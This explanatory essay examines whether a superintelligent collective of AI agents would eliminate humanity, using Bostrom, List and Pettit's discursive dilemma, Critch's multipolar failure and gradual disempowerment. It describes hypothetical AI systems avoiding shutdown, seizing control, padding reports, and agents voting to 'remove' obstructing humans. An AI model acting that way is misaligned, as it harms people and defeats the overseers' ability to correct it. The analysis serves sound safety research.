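# Would a superintelligent collective of AI agents eliminate humanity, and can its motives be predicted?

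## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. Companies already run such agents in teams of hundreds or thousands. Some people who study AI safety expect teams like these to become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some of them claim that a superintelligent collective of AI agents would see humans as an obstacle and kill all or nearly all of them. "Collective" here means many agents that can do more together than any one of them could alone, whether or not they share aims.

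Some versions of the claim come with much more argument than others. Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* describes how its writer told a table of guests that AI is a promising technology "that will probably kill us all". Objections dispute different parts of the claim. One guest doubted that machines could win, answering that a machine is just a tool and that humans would always hold the decisive power. Other critics say a superintelligent collective would have no reason to kill anyone, which disputes its motive but not necessarily its ability to win. Others say nobody can know what it would want. If they are right, that would undermine confident predictions of either survival or extinction.

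To see which answer bears on what, it helps to split the claim into five parts:

1. A superintelligent collective of AI agents exists.
2. The collective has aims.
3. Humans obstruct those aims.
4. Elimination, the deliberate killing of all or nearly all humans, is the collective's best response, meaning that it serves those aims better than anything else the collective could do.
5. The collective is able to carry this out.

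The claim depends on all five parts, but arguments for it often merge some of them. AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?*, a wiki page last revised in 2023, describes a similar scenario in three steps. First, people create AI systems that have goals and outperform humans at much valuable work, including strategy. Second, the systems use this superiority to take control of the future. Third, because they do not want what humans want, they bring about a future that humans would "disprefer". This version has no separate steps for parts three and four. Yet two parties can want different things without getting in each other's way, as is usually the case with a stamp collector and a coin collector. When one party is in another's way, the other can often go around it or pay it to move.

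The following sections examine parts two, three and four, which concern motive, and largely take the collective's existence and ability as given.

### Superintelligence and its forms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the later debate. The definition requires ability across many areas, so a program that beats every human at the board game Go but can do nothing else does not qualify.

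The bar for superintelligence depends on which humans the system is compared with. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) compare it with large groups of experts. They give the example of a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. The claim that AI would eliminate humanity needs a system close to this level, because humanity would defend itself through organisations such as armies and governments, and a system that could outthink any one person might still lose to them. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligent system would not necessarily be omniscient or omnipotent, because physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations constrain any intelligent system.

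Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system.

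Each form suits different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes the collective form as strongest on tasks that many members can divide and work on at once. Adding members or organising them better can improve such a system. Extra members help less with a task like finding a fact on the internet. The guide notes that a person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Quality superintelligence is harder to picture, and Bostrom compares it to the gap between humans and other animals. A dog could not do algebra however many extra hours it had. Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could in time build the other two, so a collective that began with numbers alone might later gain speed and quality.

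By then he had changed his view of what counts as superintelligence. His earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, excluded companies and the scientific community because "they are not intellects". They do things no individual can do, but nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The same doubt applies to a team of AI agents, which may produce superhuman results without being a single thinker to which anyone could attribute a motive.

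### Agents, goals and misalignment

An AI agent carries out tasks and decides on the intermediate steps itself. If someone asks for help with a family holiday, a simpler system such as a chatbot offers suggestions, while an agent compares flights, fills in the forms, pays, and finds another route if the airline cancels. The user may never see most of these steps.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. A man who buys a train ticket to visit his sister wants to see her for its own sake, but he wants the ticket only to get there. If she comes to him instead, he no longer needs it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the example of a tax return. People do not normally have a "drive" to fill one out, but filing it averts trouble that would get in the way of their other goals.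 Saying that an agent "wants" something here means that it reliably picks actions that bring that thing about, and does not imply any feeling.

In this claim, killing humans is an instrumental goal, so the collective need not hate anyone. Its final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one of Bostrom's examples, if humans were an obstacle to counting them. Defenders of the claim rely on two of Bostrom's theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as power and survival.

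Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or people in general want. Similar mismatches are common among people at work. If a call centre manager wants customers helped but pays staff by the number of calls they finish, some of them will hang up on customers with difficult problems.

The definition refers to both makers and people in general, who can disagree. For example, an agent that helps its owner defraud pensioners does what its owner wants but not what people in general want. Misalignment also varies in severity. An agent that pads its reports to look thorough is misaligned, and so is one that would kill for its goal, but evidence of the first kind of misalignment does not establish the second.

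### AI agents in teams

By late 2026 large teams of agents were doing serious work, most visibly in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 concurrent agents resolved a roughly 90-year-old question, whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The agents needed about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, an OpenAI researcher estimates that the computing cost several million dollars. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that in November a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Teams that write software are usually smaller. Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes a hedge fund's in-house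 tool that runs from two to more than a hundred copies of Anthropic's model Claude, which can talk to one another. Multi-agent coding had not yet spread far beyond early adopters, and the AI companies' own features for it were still previews that users had to switch on.

Whether more agents produce more intelligence is disputed. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly add speed. On hard problems the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether, so even billions of copies of today's models might not make repeated breakthroughs, though Naam grants that the data are thin. The Navier–Stokes result does not settle the dispute, because OpenAI changed the model as well as the size of the team, using a new internal model significantly more capable than its GPT-6 Astra. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*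 (2026), a scientist's reply to an essay in the journal *Science*, raises a different objection. It calls hollow the argument by analogy that, because humans together solve problems no individual can, AI agents that socialise should do the same.

A collective's organisation matters as well as its size. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared an older and a newer swarm at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Both built the database program SQLite from scratch, and the better-coordinated swarm reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

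To judge a collective's motives, we most need to know who its members are and whom they work for. Three kinds of collective need separate treatment.

A collective can consist of many copies of one model. Genewein and colleagues imagine "super-collectives" of nearly identical members that continuously share what they learn. This is possible because computers can copy an AI system's code and memory perfectly. If the model has a harmful aim, every copy starts out with it. But identical copies don't always work well together. Martin reports that in an earlier attempt at the Fermat proof, agents running Claude lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The November team had one lead, 999 helpers and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes.

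A collective can also be an organisation of different agents under one purpose. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports one engineer's advice to divide agents into specialists: one questions the user and writes a specification, and another only criticises it. The purpose belongs to the organisation as a whole, and no single member has to hold it. Philosophers call such an organisation a group agent when it works well enough to be described as having its own beliefs, aims and decisions. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a fully automated corporation, whose aims might differ from those of the agents inside it.

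The remaining kind is a mixed population of agents that serve rival owners. One company's purchasing agent haggles with another company's sales agent, and prices or auctions coordinate them without anyone planning it. The phrase "what the collective wants" may not refer to anything in this case. Today's agents are also weakest in this setting. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes them as efficient when they can treat another agent as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but likely to have trouble when the other agent is a long-lived peer with its own goals. A population without a common aim can still do damage. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Bariach and Harry Law argue that making each model well behaved is not enough once agents begin to collaborate.

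Real cases will not fit these categories neatly. Two competing banks may rent copies of the same model. Genewein and colleagues observe that the "specialists" in today's teams are often a single general model given different instructions. Anyone who predicts what "the AIs" would do to humanity therefore has to say whether coming from the same model would influence the agents more than working for different owners.

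### Losing control and being killed

Four words for bad outcomes often stand in for one another, although they describe different events.

| Term | What happens | Do people die? |
|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | Humans permanently lose control over humanity's future | Not necessarily |
| Takeover | AI systems seize control and so disempower humans | Not necessarily |
| Elimination | AI systems deliberately kill all or nearly all humans | Yes, by intent |
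| Extinction | No humans remain, whatever the cause | Yes, by intent or not |

People could be disempowered without a takeover if they handed one decision after another to faster systems until they could no longer take any of them back. They could also go extinct without being deliberately eliminated, because industry run by AI systems might make the planet uninhabitable as a by-product, even if no system had adopted human deaths as a goal. An elimination that left a few thousand survivors would not be extinction. So refuting the claim that AI agents would eliminate humanity would not rule out other dangers, and proving that humans will lose control would not establish that claim.

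The AI Impacts page shows how easily a writer can shift from one outcome to another. In the title, AI Impacts asks about disempowerment: whether AI agents will "control the future". It then calls the subject the most discussed "AI extinction scenario". It lists both gradually building up social and economic power and a plan for "destroying humanity" among the ways AI systems might gain control. In the last step, the outcome is only a future that humans would disprefer, which would also describe a world where everyone lives comfortably under rules they dislike.

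Disempowerment and elimination need different evidence. One argument on the AI Impacts page is that AI systems will be so much faster than people that waiting for human decisions will become too great a disadvantage. If that is right, it supports disempowerment but gives no reason to expect killing. AI Impacts remarks that losing control of the future "isn't necessarily bad", and sets a high burden of proof for the destruction of humanity. Anyone arguing that lost control would lead to elimination still has to show that humans would obstruct the collective's aims after losing control, and that killing them would serve those aims better than leaving them alive.

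## Deciding whether a collective of AI agents has aims of its own

The second part of the claim is that the collective has aims, which does not follow from its members having them. A crowd on a busy street has no destination, even though every pedestrian in it is going somewhere. If a collective of AI agents is like that crowd, it has no aims for humans to obstruct, although they may still obstruct particular members. If it is like a company or an army, it may have aims that differ from those of its members, and a forecast based on the members alone could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

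### When a group counts as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential theory of group agency. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have beliefs, which are states that represent how things are, and goals, which are states that represent how it would like things to be. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. List's example is a person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there to get it.

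A company can meet all three conditions without a brain. Its accounts and market reports describe its circumstances, its targets set its goals, and its staff act on that information to pursue those goals.

List judges whether a group is an agent by what we need in order to explain its behaviour. If we cannot explain what the group does without attributing beliefs and goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has them. Economists explain firms this way, and scholars of international relations often model the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as two strategic players. Attributing a joint goal to the pedestrians on a street would explain nothing. Cooperation is not enough to make a group an agent either. When workers go on strike or villagers provide a public good together, List still locates the agency in the individuals, even if they share an intention. But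 a group can be an agent even when its members disagree about its direction, as when a cabinet that is split over a war still takes the country into it.

Philosophers disagree about how literally to take this. Daniel Dennett held that something is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. List treats successful prediction only as evidence that the three conditions hold. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals synchronise their intentions. To predict what a collective will do, we can leave much of this open and ask whether treating it as one agent predicts its behaviour better than studying its members one at a time.

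### Three agents vote on removing humans

Suppose three AI agents manage a large project together. They agree that they should remove the humans around it if and only if two conditions hold: humans could stop the project, and the project outweighs human objections. Each agent reasons consistently, but they disagree about whether the two conditions hold.

| | Humans could stop the project | The project outweighs human objections | So remove them |
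|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | No | No |
| Agent B | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but only Agent C accepts the conclusion. If the agents vote directly on removal, the humans stay by two votes to one, but if they vote on the premises and adopt the conclusion that follows, the collective removes the humans. With the agents' views unchanged, the voting procedure determines what the collective "wants".

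The puzzle comes from the study of courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both that a valid contract existed and that the defendant breached it. If the judges' opinions follow the pattern in the table, the defendant is found not liable when they vote on liability directly, but liable when they vote on the two conditions separately. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its majority on every question risks contradicting itself, so it must sometimes overrule a majority to keep its views consistent.

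With more premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. A majority accepts each point, so voting on the points separately commits the group to the sacrifice, but every employee rejects one point and therefore opposes the sacrifice.

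The same can happen to the AI agents if they add a third premise, that no milder measure would work. Suppose Agent A rejects only the premise that the project outweighs human objections, Agent B only the premise that humans could stop it, and Agent C only the premise that nothing milder would work. Each agent then opposes removing humans, but each premise has a two-to-one majority. A collective that votes premise by premise would therefore remove humans, even though an inspector who examined every member would find none in favor of it.

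A better voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that, under a few modest conditions, no procedure can turn every combination of consistent individual judgments into consistent group judgments. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) proved a similar result that also covers numerical estimates, and they mention that the problem can arise when combining the inputs of several AI agents. The conditions include that the procedure must accept any consistent set of opinions, treat all members equally, always return a consistent answer, and settle each question only by what members think about that question. When three or more questions depend on one another, a group must give up at least one of the conditions.

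What a group ends up wanting depends on which condition it gives up. It can let the premises decide, as above. It can keep the majority's "no" on removal and reject a premise instead, concluding, for example, that the project does not outweigh human objections. Or it can let one member decide everything, which guarantees consistency but ends equality between members.

The order of the votes matters too. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When the party considers other spending in September, its earlier promises limit what it can consistently say. Earlier decisions also limit a collective of AI agents that keeps a record of settled points. If the agents in the table accept one premise on Monday and the other on Tuesday, removal follows from the record on Wednesday. If they vote on removal first and record a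 "no", they must later reject a premise that most of them believe in order to stay consistent.

The result can also depend on whether members report their opinions honestly. Dietrich and List show that when three or more questions are connected, any rule that treats members equally and meets a few other basic conditions will sometimes let a member change the outcome by misreporting its opinion. In the premise-by-premise vote, if Agent A pretended to believe that humans cannot stop the project, the premise that they can would fail, and the collective would let the humans stay.

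Most teams of AI agents do not hold formal votes, but every team that acts together has some rule for combining its members' views. Dietrich and List define such rules broadly enough to include the way animals settle on a direction of travel by moving. In a team of AI agents, the rule might be whatever method a summarising agent uses to combine fifty reports. The earlier example shows that a collective's aims can differ from its members' aims, but not that this would happen often or usually harm humans. Requiring every agent to agree before any irreversible step would have protected the humans in both versions of the example.

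### Copies, organisations and mixed populations

A thousand copies of one model that answer unrelated customers are not a group agent, because they share no records and no project. Treating them as one agent adds nothing to what we could learn from a single copy. The Anthropic team that reproduced the Fermat proof is much closer to being a group agent, because its members shared their records and worked towards a single goal. "The team is trying to prove the theorem" explains what they did better than a separate explanation for each member would. But people gave the team that goal, and it covered only one project.

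An automated company staffed by different specialists is a clearer candidate for lasting aims of its own, and the discursive dilemma seems most likely to matter there. One agent estimates the costs, another assesses the legal risk, a third judges what rivals will do, and the company's plan follows from their answers. This ordinary division of labour settles the plan premise by premise, so the company could adopt a plan that none of the specialists would have endorsed. If a lead agent makes every decision, the company's aims will be close to the lead's, although the lead still depends on what the specialists report.

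A group of agents that work for rival owners and interact only as buyers and sellers will usually fail List's test, because a market has no goals of its own. Such agents could still form a group agent by setting up common institutions, as separate states have done in forming federations. Whether a coalition of AI systems would hold together is discussed in the comparison of elimination with its alternatives.

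Copies of one model are more likely to share aims than a group of different models, because copying preserves whatever aims training produced. If the copies also have the same information, they will tend to give the same answers. When they all agree, any sensible procedure for combining their answers will return the one they gave. The discursive dilemma then disappears, and predicting the collective's motive only requires predicting the model's.

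Copies of the same model do not always share the same aim in practice. Two copies may each aim to get the best deal for their own client, but if one client is buying a house from the other, the copies will work against each other.

Copies may also share errors, which would weaken one of the main advantages of a group. Dietrich and List retell an experiment that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which about 800 visitors to an agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but the middle one was 1,207 pounds, close to the actual weight of 1,198, because people erred in different directions. Perfect copies of one visitor would all have made the same guess, so their errors would not have cancelled out.

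Nicolas de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of majority voting on yes-or-no questions in the 18th century. If each voter is right more than half the time and they err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If all 101 make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no better than a single voter. Dietrich and List call the assumptions behind their version of Condorcet's theorem very unrealistic, so even human groups will often fall short of these figures.

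Shared flaws affect how much comfort or alarm we should take from agreement within a collective. Suppose one copy wrongly concludes that humans are about to sabotage the project. Other copies that check its reasoning may agree only because they share the flaw that misled it. Copies do differ somewhat, since they read different documents, keep different notes and choose their words partly at random. Agents from different developers should differ more, though their training texts overlap. Only experiments on groups of agents can show how far their errors coincide.

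### Whether the next rise in intelligence will be social

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) predicts that the next rise in intelligence will come from many minds, human and artificial, working together and checking one another. It argues that the familiar picture of superintelligence, a single machine that improves itself into a godlike mind, is almost certainly wrong.

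They argue partly from history that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together rather than from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions handle problems that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not know what the accounting system did for the wider economy.

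Their other evidence comes from inside single models. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They found that this reasoning resembled a debate in which different voices argue, question, verify and reconcile. By amplifying this conversation, they found that it helped cause the models' better results on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to debate, and rewarding base models only for correct answers increased the behaviour.

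This is good evidence that debate can improve reasoning. It is weaker evidence about a population of separate agents, because the voices in these debates belong to one model that works on one problem and has to give one answer. Agents serving rival owners would share none of this unless someone arranged it.

Evans and colleagues describe a future with eight billion humans and eventually trillions of AI agents. An agent with a hard task could create copies of itself, give them different subtasks and recombine the results. Evans and colleagues argue that training each agent to behave well will not be enough at that scale. They want institutions with defined roles, like those of judge and jury in a courtroom, and AI systems that audit other AI systems.

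If Evans and colleagues are right, there may never be a single collective whose motives determine humanity's fate. But a plural world would still contain group agents. They compare it to corporations and states, which act in ways that no individual member can fully control. We would then have to ask about the motives of each well-organised group separately, and one hostile group might be enough to cause a disaster.

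In the reply *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Petter Holme points out that groups can also become more stupid. Holme's examples are academic science, where returns on investment are falling, and the public debates about AI. Holme considers it possible, and not yet ruled out, that collective intelligence and collective stupidity now balance out. If so, neither humans nor AI agents trained on human knowledge would get much further.

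OpenAI's later Navier–Stokes result is evidence against such a limit in mathematics, but weaker evidence against one in fields like politics, where no computer can check the answer. Holme also advises against basing arguments on analogies with human society, because commercial pressure may soon make systems of AI agents quite unlike one. That advice weakens the historical part of Evans and colleagues' case, as well as any argument that AI collectives will behave like conquering armies. It does not affect the discursive dilemma, which is a logical result and applies to any agents that judge connected questions.

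### Humans as part of the collective

Most versions of the claim place humans outside the collective, but Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, has long argued that humans are part of it. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he uses the term "Global Brain" for the intelligent network that people form with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. The network makes decisions, solves problems and discovers new ideas, but no person, organisation or machine controls it.

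Heylighen (2012), in *A brain in a vat cannot break out*, argued that superhuman intelligence could arise only in a network of this kind, because intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world, which a closed-off machine lacks. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies the same idea to current AI. Most written human knowledge has already been used for training, so further progress needs new data. Heylighen thinks people, helped by AI, robots and scientific instruments, are best placed to collect it, with humans and AI systems each making up for the other's limitations.

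If this is right, killing humans would damage the collective's ability to learn about the world. But this would protect humans only as long as they supplied something the network could not get more easily elsewhere. The robots and sensors that help people gather data today might eventually gather it without them. Heylighen denies that an independent AI system could ever do this, and much of the disagreement with those who fear elimination is about whether it could.

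Being part of the network might also be unpleasant. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, expects AI systems to connect users, cloud platforms and everyday devices into one or more global networks, which could develop goals and act as agents. People would be nodes in these networks, supplying data and receiving content that influences what they do, as social media users already do.

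Schneider also describes a "megasystem control problem", in which AI systems built separately by rival companies interact and may together behave in ways that no company designed. Testing one system at a time could miss such behavior.

The problem is serious even if such networks never have goals. Schneider compares them to flocks of birds and macroeconomic systems, which can behave in complex ways without wanting anything as a whole. To show that a network has aims, we would need behaviour that the aims of its users and owners cannot explain. Social media does not yet provide a clear case, because the companies' desire for profit explains why their platforms are designed to hold people's attention. Schneider accepts that it is hard to tell whether a global brain already exists, because it could have hidden capacities.

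### Harm that no member chose

When depositors hear that a bank is in trouble, each of them has a good reason to withdraw money at once, and together they can ruin the bank. None of them wanted to ruin it, and they decided nothing as a group, so it would be a mistake to look for their motive for ruining it.

A collective of AI agents can produce a bad outcome without deciding to, so not every such outcome has a motive behind it. A decision depends on what the decider believes and wants, so we can ask whether the outcome would have been different if the collective as a whole had believed or wanted something else. In a bank run, the depositors as a whole have no belief or goal of this kind. The distinction affects the remedy, because threats, offers and arguments can change a decision, whereas a bank run calls for different rules, such as deposit insurance.

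#### Multipolar failure

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction although no single person or system causes it. "Multipolar" means that there are several AI-enabled powers rather than one. The main story concerns a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Companies adopt AI software that manages staff and makes business decisions. Those that hold back fall behind.
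2. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, in fields such as materials, construction and manufacturing, until they no longer need input from anyone else.
3. Software and robots replace almost all their workers. Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm.
4. The companies make deals so quickly that regulators and even their own boards lose track.
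5. People realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but they now depend on the companies and cannot stop them.
6. Industry uses up or destroys things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up, but countries relax their regulations to attract business. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more leads to it, whichever agents carry out the steps.

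Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it does not matter much who is in front. Critch chooses not to call such processes agents because he thinks doing so would confuse more than it helps. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles and market structure explain these outcomes better than the behaviour of particular firms. The production web causes human extinction without aiming at it, so it is not a case of elimination.

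The main objection is that the story works only if the companies' AI systems are misaligned in the ordinary way. A system that served its owners faithfully would warn them about the danger and work as hard to secure their oxygen as to build factories. Human companies also compete fiercely, yet most of what they produce ends up serving people.

A defender of the story can reply that the owners would give up control. Each board tells its AI system to stop asking for approval, because approval takes time and rivals no longer wait for it. All the boards would prefer to slow down together, but any board that slowed down alone would fall behind. The dispute depends on whether the boards and their very capable AI systems would fail to reach an agreement they all want. The story offers little argument that they would fail, so it describes a possible route to extinction without showing that it is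 likely.

#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument that covers governments and culture as well as companies. They start by observing that these institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and spread it.

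As AI takes over this work, institutions lose a reason to look after people. Formal controls such as elections and consumer choice weaken too. When people lose influence in one area, they lose it faster in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence politics, and a government that no longer relies on taxes from wages would have less reason to resist them. Eventually people could lose their influence permanently, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

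However, people can keep power over institutions that do not need their labour. Retired people, for example, vote, own shares and draw pensions. People with loyal and capable AI advisers might also see the danger early enough to pass laws to prevent it. But today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and no society has tested whether such rights survive when almost nobody's work is needed. Even if the whole argument is correct, it supports a forecast that humans would lose power, not that they would be eliminated.

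#### Selection among competing systems

Selection could spread harmful traits without any planning. For this to happen, AI systems must differ from one another, and people or other AI systems must copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. Suppose that a thousand teams of AI agents sell services, and a few happen to be better at acquiring computing power and avoiding shutdown. Those few last longer, earn more and attract more imitators. After enough rounds of copying, most teams have these traits. Such teams might eventually compete with humans for energy or land.

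Heylighen objects that selection works differently on technology than on living things. Organisms had to keep themselves alive, so evolution gave them a drive to survive. People keep and copy technologies that are useful to them, which should favour helpful AI systems over selfish ones.

This reply is strong when the customers are people who can judge what helps them. It is weaker when a product helps its buyer but harms other people, as fraud software does. It is weakest in an economy like Critch's production web, where AI companies mostly sell to each other.

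Another objection is that looking after humans would take only a tiny share of a rich automated economy, so systems that did so would be at very little disadvantage to systems that did not. That seems plausible in the long run, but early in a race even a small advantage could decide which systems survive.

Selection can also produce collectives with real aims. If only companies that consistently plan for growth survive, the best explanation of what each survivor does may be that it wants to grow. List's test would then give us reason to say that the company has that aim, even if none of its founders or agents chose it.

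## Finding out where the aims would come from

A company can end up with the aim of growing because rivals without that aim went out of business. The AI agents inside it get most of their aims from the way people build and train them, and researchers disagree about what that process produces. Some argue that a highly intelligent system could have almost any aim. Some expect AI systems to absorb human values from the human writing they learn from, while others expect training to give them aims nobody intended. These views could all be partly true, because a system that could in principle have almost any aim might in practice end up with a mixture of human values and aims that training produced by accident.

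### Almost any aim is possible

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence does not determine its final goals. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. An agent could use that skill to cure malaria or to calculate digits of pi for ever.

Many people object that a truly intelligent being would see that killing billions of people is wrong, and so would not do it. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a system could know that killing is wrong and not care. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some moral facts do move everyone who fully grasps them, a system could plan superbly and still lack what it takes to fully grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays.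 The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, including arranging to see the dentist on Tuesdays.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He sets such cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

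Armstrong mainly argues by asking what someone who denies this has to believe. If no highly intelligent system could have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, then a society that badly wanted to build one with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. Armstrong also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent system that does nothing except answer questions accurately. Someone could connect it to an ordinary AI agent whose goal is to make paperclips. The agent would ask the oracle which of its options leads to the most paperclips and then choose that option, so the two together would be a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who thinks this combination is impossible must also think the oracle is impossible.

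He applies the point to groups in a footnote. Even if every AI system above some level of intelligence became moral, people could still link many systems below that level into a single organisation and set it to pursue any goal they liked. A proof that very intelligent individual systems are always moral would therefore not cover a collective.

These arguments are convincing about which minds can exist, but they don't establish how likely any of them is. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice, whether that goal is arbitrary or respects humans. Armstrong thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely for the systems people could build, but do not prove it. He points out that the first such systems will come from particular teams that use particular methods and aim at a narrow range of goals. His only lesson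 for designers is that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

In 2012 Bostrom also expected that an AI system with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is less clear now, because developers trained today's most capable systems on vast amounts of human writing instead of programming a single goal into them.

### Intelligence without ambition

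The psychologist Steven Pinker starts from the same premise as Bostrom but reaches a reassuring conclusion. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". He concludes that a clever machine has no particular reason to want to rule anyone, and that people who expect it to are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto it. He traces the urges of human despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped the hormones and brains of one species of primate. He finds it telling that few of the people who fear AI imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* similarly argues that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct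 that leads animals to dominate others.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligent machines would want power for its own sake. But the claim that AI agents would eliminate humanity doesn't depend on that assumption. A collective that wanted only to count sand might seize control because that would help it count. Armstrong, like Pinker, separates goals from intelligence, but he expects almost any agent to find accumulating power useful.

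Pinker was also calm in 2015 because he thought progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", which would give engineers plenty of time to add safeguards, as they had with cars and table saws. That reason is much weaker now that OpenAI's agents have resolved the Navier–Stokes question. But his argument about dominance does not depend on the pace of progress, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he still calls most doom scenarios preposterous.

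### Values learned from human writing

Heylighen agrees with Pinker that AI has no urge to dominate, but he rejects the view, shared by Pinker and Bostrom, that goals are separate from intelligence. He argues that language models lack the drives that living things have, and that they learn values and knowledge together.

An animal's evolved drive to survive pushes it towards what it needs and away from what would kill it. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can do harm. Even a bacterium changes direction when the food around it becomes scarcer. Heylighen also traces ambition to evolution, because animals that competed for scarce resources evolved an urge to take them and keep others away. A language model has no such history. If the electricity failed, it would stop and do nothing to get the power back. Its goals come from whoever types the request. Heylighen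 thinks that selection for usefulness makes these systems submissive, sometimes so much that they flatter their users and encourage their delusions.

The argument about knowledge and values begins with the number of possibilities an intelligent system faces. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns, a chess game has 30<sup>60</sup> possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. No computer could check them all, so an intelligent system has to ignore almost everything and attend to what is relevant. Researchers call this the frame problem.

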